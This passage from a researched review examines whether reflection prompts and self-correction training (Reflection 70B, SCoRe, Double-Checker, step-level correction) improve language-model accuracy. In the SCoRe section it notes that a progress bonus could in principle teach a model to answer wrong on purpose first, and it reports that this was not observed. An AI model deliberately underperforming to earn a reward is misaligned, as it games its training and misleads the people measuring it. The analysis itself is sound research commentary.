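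The second experiment would replace the reflection with different text, as suggested for Run A. *Thought Branches* (2025) reports that sentences written by hand or borrowed from other contexts had small, inconsistent effects on a model's behaviour, while sentences the model generated at that point had large ones. The researcher should therefore sample many reflections from the same draft, sort them into approving and critical ones, and let the model write an output after each. The critical ones should stop before stating a new answer, which the model could otherwise copy.

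## Models trained to reflect

Unlike a prompt, training changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A model that tends to approve whatever it has written will probably do the same when a prompt asks it to reflect. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example texts, which can include reflections that find real errors. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, software scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. If the score depends on the answer, training can favour reflections that lead to right answers.

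It doesn't have to work out that way. A model can also raise its score by improving its first answer and never changing it.

### Reflection 70B

Reflection 70B's developers trained it to use the three-part prompt's tags. Matt Shumer, chief executive of the start-up HyperWrite, announced the model on 5 September 2024 as a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. He called it "the world's top open-source model" (VentureBeat, 2024). According to the model's description, which the hosting company DeepInfra reproduces in *Reflection-Llama-3.1-70B*, each tag was a special token and the company Glaive generated the synthetic training data. Under the recommended prompt, the model was to use reflection tags only if it detected a mistake.

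Outside testers struggled to reproduce the published scores. Some suspected the hosted version was passing requests to Anthropic's Claude. Glaive's founder, Sahil Chaudhary, denied this. In October he published a post-mortem with the weights, training data and evaluation code. He blamed some of the inflated scores on a bug in how the evaluation code handled responses from an external service.

| Benchmark | Original score | Corrected score |
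|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 79.7% | 70.8% |
| GSM8K | 99.2% | 95.22% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 90.13% | 87.63% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 91% | 89.02% |
| GPQA | 55.3% | 55.6% |
| MMLU | 89.9% | 90.94% |

Chaudhary wrote that he had reproduced all but two of the original scores. Yuchen Jin, whose company Hyperbolic Labs had hosted the model, objected that at least four had changed.

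Even the corrected scores don't show what the reflections contributed. The developers scored only the output section, so there is no record of how many draft answers the model corrected or made wrong. They also published no comparison with a Llama model trained on the same material without the reflections.

A Twitter user called Kristoph ran an informal outside test comparing Reflection 70B with the original Llama model on eight subjects from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Reflection 70B scored within 1 to 2% of Llama in seven subjects and 3% higher in mathematics. *Report*, a forum thread started by gileneo (2024), contains a repost of Kristoph's notes.

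This is weak evidence. The post gives no question counts or margins of error, and Kristoph had to change the question format to get usable answers from Reflection 70B. That model also received its recommended prompt, which asks for reasoning, while Llama received no system prompt. This difference could explain the gain in mathematics. Still, the result shows no sign of the large improvement Shumer had announced.

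### Correction before any reflection training

During pre-training, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (Essential AI, 2025) tested whether models could already correct errors at this stage. The study used 40 checkpoints, which are copies saved at different points in the pre-training of OLMo-2 models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters.

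For most of their planted-error tests, the researchers had a stronger model alter a correct chain of thought so that it led to a wrong answer. They then added "Wait," after it and let the checkpoint continue. They did this with six question sets covering mathematics, code, logic and general knowledge, for a total of 240 combinations of checkpoint and question set. In 231 of them, the checkpoint corrected at least one planted error.

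One correction among hundreds or thousands of questions is a low bar, so the trend with pre-training computation is more informative. The researchers estimated this computation as 6*nt*, where *n* is the number of parameters and *t* the number of training tokens. Accuracy on planted errors rose with the logarithm of this estimate, with an average correlation of 0.76 across the six sets.

They also compared "Wait," with no added text and with "Wait, I made a mistake". On a set of arithmetic problems, accuracy with "Wait," closely matched

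*e* × *A*(told) + (1 − *e*) × *A*(untold),

where *e* is the share of responses in which the model explicitly acknowledged an error, *A*(told) is accuracy after "Wait, I made a mistake", and *A*(untold) is the accuracy of silent correction with no added text. In other words, a model that acknowledged an error on its own did about as well as one that had been told about it. Essential AI takes this as proof that explicit reflection improves accuracy. But a model may acknowledge errors mainly on the problems where they are easiest to see, and the formula can't separate that from a benefit of the acknowledgement itself.

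Results were much weaker on the checkpoints' own mistakes. In 154 of the 240 combinations, the checkpoints corrected at least one mistake, and the average correlation between accuracy and computation was only about 0.36. The test was hard because the researchers kept only questions that every checkpoint of the same size had answered wrongly.

Explicit acknowledgements of error rose more steadily, with an average correlation of about 0.72. The researchers conclude that models learn to notice their own errors before they learn to fix them. But every draft in the test was wrong, so a model that became more likely to write "I got it wrong" after any draft would produce the same trend.

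The planted-error results suggest that even a model not trained to reflect has some ability that a prompt can use. They also match the pattern in Tsui's experiments, where models corrected planted errors far more easily than natural ones.

### Why imitation was not enough

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, tried to train models to correct their own errors. In their method, SCoRe, the model solves a problem in the first turn. In the second, it is told that there might be an error in its solution and is asked to correct any error and rewrite the solution. The instruction is the same whether the first answer is right or wrong.

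The Google DeepMind researchers first tried supervised fine-tuning on Gemini 1.5 Flash. One training set contained the model's own successful corrections, and another paired its wrong solutions with right ones to the same problem. They also tried adding examples in which both solutions were right, to teach the model to leave right answers unchanged. The fix and break rates below are calculated from their published results on 500 problems from MATH.

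| Training | First → second accuracy | Fix rate | Break rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% → 41.4% | 9.7% | 30.0% |
| Successful corrections | 55.4% → 41.2% | 12.1% | 35.4% |
| Successful corrections and right–right examples | 53.6% → 54.0% | 5.6% | 4.1% |
| Wrong–right pairs | 52.4% → 54.2% | 11.3% | 6.9% |
| Wrong–right pairs and right–right examples | 55.0% → 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% → 64.4% | 14.5% | 2.3% |

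The model trained only on successful corrections changed more than a third of its right answers to wrong ones, perhaps because every training example began with a wrong answer. When the training data also included examples in which both the first and revised answers were right, no answer switched between right and wrong, so training had produced confirmatory reflection.

Kumar and colleagues identify two causes. The first is that the examples contain the base model's mistakes, while the trained model makes different ones. During training, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of the base model's answers and worse at correcting its own new ones. Kumar told VentureBeat that a model could learn to fix the base model's mistakes without learning to detect its own.

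The other cause is that two strategies fit the training examples equally well. A model can learn to improve a poor first answer, or to give the best possible first answer and repeat it. Ordinary reinforcement learning deals with the outdated mistakes, since the model practises on answers it has just written, but it still led to the second strategy. Both the first and second answers improved during training without the gap between them widening.

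### How SCoRe discourages superficial edits

SCoRe discourages the model from repeating its first answer, using two stages of training. The first stage rewards the model only if its second answer is right, and penalises it if its first answers drift from those of the original model. The penalty uses the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Because the first answers can't improve much, the model has to revise them to increase its reward.

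In the second stage, the model earns a reward for each right answer, plus a bonus for progress. Let *r*₁ and *r*₂ be 1 if the first and second answers are right and 0 if they are wrong. Leaving out a smaller penalty for drift, the total is

*r*₁ + *r*₂ + α(*r*₂ − *r*₁),

where α is a positive number, ideally above 1. The table uses α = 2 as an illustration.

| First answer → second answer | Reward without the bonus | Reward with the bonus |
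|---|---|---|
| Right → right | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong → right | 1 | 3 |
| Right → wrong | 1 | −1 |
| Wrong → wrong | 0 | 0 |

A superficial edit earns nothing because it leaves a wrong answer wrong. A real correction earns a large bonus, and changing a right answer to a wrong one brings an equally large penalty. A wrong answer followed by a right one therefore earns more than two right answers, which could in principle teach a model to get its first answer wrong. This apparently didn't happen on MATH, where first-answer accuracy was 60.0% with or without the bonus.

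Both stages seem to matter. The second answer scored 4.4 points higher than the first with the full method, compared with 2.2 points without the first stage and 2.6 without the bonus. These differences amount to about ten problems out of 500, so their exact size is uncertain. The overall gain is more certain, because the trained model corrected 29 wrong answers and made only 7 correct ones wrong.

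Kumar and colleagues describe the result as a 15.6-point improvement in self-correction. The original model lost 11.2 points of accuracy when it revised its first answers, and the trained model gained 4.4. Most of the improvement comes from avoiding that loss, which a user of the original model could also have done by keeping the first answer. Accuracy rose 11.8 points from the original model's first answers to the trained model's second answers, and 7.4 of those points came from better first answers.

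A model trained in the ordinary way, with a reward for one answer only, scored 61.8% on its first attempt. SCoRe's second answers scored 2.6 points higher but required writing a second solution. That could still be a good use of tokens. With 32 solutions per problem, voting among independent solutions gained 7.4 points, while voting after generating 16 solutions and revising each once gained 10.5. In Mirzaei's tests with equal inference budgets, however, prompting models not trained to revise their answers consistently did worse than voting.

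The method also worked for code. After training on one set of programming problems, Gemini 1.0 Pro's score on HumanEval rose from 52.4% on its first attempt to 64.6% on its second. Before training, the score had risen from 53.7% to 56.7%.

The model in these experiments doesn't write a separate critique. In one example, it had to find the remainder when 4 × 6 × 8 is divided by 7. It first multiplied the numbers to get 192 and gave the wrong remainder. In its second solution, it replaced 8 with 1, which has the same remainder, and correctly reduced 24 to 3, without saying what had gone wrong the first time. In *S2R*, Ma, Wang and colleagues train explicit checking as well. They start with supervised examples of repeated verification and correction, then apply reinforcement learning.

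### Training a model to write critiques

Reasoning models often write "wait" and reconsider, but they can still be poor at criticising a finished solution. In *Double-Checker*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested two Qwen models that had learned to reason by imitating the output of DeepSeek-R1 (distillation). The researchers prompted the models to critique their own solutions to AIME 2024 problems. The 7-billion-parameter model followed the prompt and wrote an informative critique in 0% of cases, and the 32-billion-parameter model in 8.5%. After the models revised their solutions, accuracy rose only from 57.1% to 58.7% for the smaller model and from 72.1% to 72.9% for the larger.

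The measure requires a model to both follow the requested format and write something useful, so a low figure could mean that the model did not follow the format or that it wrote nothing useful. Either would be a problem for a developer who uses the three-part prompt.

Xu and colleagues then trained the models on 1,730 examples, a mix of ordinary solutions and critiques. To make each critique, they had a strong model solve a problem and checked its answer against the correct one. They told a strong model whether the answer was right and asked it to write the critique. If the answer was wrong, a model used the critique to try again, and they kept the example only if the new answer was right. Each critique had an analysis, suggestions and a verdict.

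Once trained, the model solves the problem and writes a summary. It then receives only the question and that summary, and writes a critique. Unless it accepts the answer in the critique, it solves the problem again. The 7-billion-parameter model could do this up to three times.

| 7-billion-parameter model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | Olympiad Bench | GPQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
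| Original | 56.7% | 43.7% | 85.6% | 48.9% | 20.7% | 51.1% |
| Trained on the same questions, no critiques | 57.1% | 43.3% | 88.8% | 56.3% | 24.2% | 53.9% |
| Double-Checker | 66.4% | 48.1% | 91.0% | 59.7% | 44.4% | 61.9% |

The middle row is the right comparison because it removes the effect of extra practice on the questions. Double-Checker's average is 8 points higher than that row's, but half of the difference comes from GPQA, a four-option test on which the other two versions scored below the 25% expected from guessing. Those versions probably had trouble finishing or giving readable answers. Double-Checker's average advantage on the four mathematics tests is 4.9 points.

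Some of the gain could also come from extra attempts, since Double-Checker had up to four attempts at each problem and the comparison model had one. When the researchers let the original model reflect and refine without any training, it averaged 53.7%, so more attempts alone probably don't account for the whole gain. Comparing Double-Checker with a vote among several independent solutions would have been a stronger test.

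### Correcting a step before moving on

*Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) trains a model to correct itself partway through a solution, which is closer to a single pass. The training uses pairs of continuations, one preferred and one rejected.

In the first stage, both continuations follow a correct partial solution. The preferred one is a correct next step and the rejected one is a mistake. In the second stage, the mistake is already part of the solution. The preferred continuation flags it and gives a corrected step, while the rejected one carries on as if nothing were wrong. For each pair in this stage, the training reduces

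−log σ(β[Δ(correction) − Δ(carrying on)]),

where Δ is the change in a continuation's log-probability compared with a fixed reference model, β sets the strength of the preference, and σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The quantity falls as the correction becomes more likely relative to carrying on.

The researchers trained seven models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and tested them on four sets of mathematics and science problems. Average accuracy rose by 0.5 to 5.2 points, depending on the model. The model that gained 5.2 points improved mostly by learning to choose better steps, since it gained 4.8 points when trained only to do that. Training the models to correct mistakes as well added a further 0.1 to 2.3 points across the seven models.

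In another version, GPT-4o wrote an explanation of each mistake, and the models learned to produce an explanation between the flag and the correction. Adding the explanations changed average accuracy by between −0.3 and +0.7 points. Written diagnosis, which makes up most of a reflection section, seems to have mattered less than replacing the bad step.

Gains were smaller on Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-14B. The researchers suggest that these newer models already corrected themselves more often, so they had less to learn. Every second-stage example contains a mistake, so that stage doesn't directly teach a model to leave correct steps alone. Average accuracy still rose on all seven models, so any harm from wrongly flagging correct steps was smaller than the benefits.

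### What the prompt adds to a model that already reasons

A reasoning model usually works through a problem in a separate block before it begins its visible response. If *z* is this built-in reasoning, the earlier formula for a single pass becomes

P(*z*, *r*, *s*, *y* | *x*) = P(*z* | *x*) × P(*r* | *x*, *z*) × P(*s* | *x*, *z*, *r*) × P(*y* | *x*, *z*, *r*, *s*).

The model may therefore have found and checked an answer in *z* before it starts the prompt's thinking section. That section could restate the earlier work, and the reflection would then review an answer the model had already checked at least once and kept. Kang and colleagues found that most reflections only confirm an answer, even inside the built-in reasoning. Meincke and colleagues found that step-by-step prompts gave reasoning models gains of about 3% at most.

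The instruction could still help by changing *z*, for instance by making the model check more before it responds. Developers can now ask for that more directly through the effort settings that OpenAI and Anthropic offer.

Built-in reasoning also makes the prompt harder to study. Stopping the response just before the reflection gives a draft written after all of *z*, so the count excludes any errors the model caught earlier. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, developers never receive Claude's raw reasoning, only a summary written by a different model or an empty block, and they pay for the full reasoning either way.

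### What developers now advise

Anthropic used to recommend prompts much like this one. An older example put reasoning and the answer in separate tags, and Anthropic also advised users to have Claude reflect on and check its work. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* now recommends a general instruction such as "think thoroughly" over a handwritten list of steps. Step-by-step prompting remains a fallback for when built-in thinking is off, but developers can't turn it off on some models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5.

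The same guide still recommends asking most models to check their answers against stated criteria before they finish. It describes this as a reliable way to catch errors in code and mathematics, but gives no figures. Its suggested wording also requires the user to supply the criteria, which the three-part prompt does not.

Claude Opus 5 is an exception. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* advises developers to remove instructions such as "double-check your answer", because the model already checks its work and the instruction adds cost without improving results. This is the closest thing to a developer's verdict on adding a reflection section to a strong reasoning model, but it too lacks published measurements.

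Some of these models may refuse the three-part prompt because of its thinking section. Anthropic warns that six of them, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5, may refuse a request to put their internal reasoning in the response, and it recommends reading the summarised thinking instead. Anthropic says it shows summaries to prevent misuse, so the refusals are not evidence about accuracy. But a developer who moves an old prompt to a new model could lose answers to these refusals.

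OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* does not advise for or against step-by-step prompts. Its advice on checking concerns programming, where GPT-6 Astra tends to test small changes more broadly than necessary. The guide suggests telling the model to repeat or extend its tests only if a new change, a failure or an unresolved concern justifies it. Like the original Reflection 70B prompt, this makes further checking conditional.

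Independent measurements on the latest models are scarce. Product Compass' *Claude Fable 5 Prompting* reports five rounds of informal experiments in which every effort level solved the same problems by the same method, and the extra time at higher levels went to rechecking and caveats. If the lowest setting solved all the problems, rechecking could not have increased the number solved. The experiments also varied the effort setting rather than the prompt.

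Most studies of reflection prompts used models much weaker than today's. Hebenstreit et al. and Wang and Zhao tested nothing stronger than GPT-4, and Huang's checklist pilot used two open models from 2024. Their results could overstate or understate how much reflection helps a current model, which has fewer errors left to fix but may also be better at leaving right answers alone, as Gemini 3 Pro was in the tests by Stav and colleagues.
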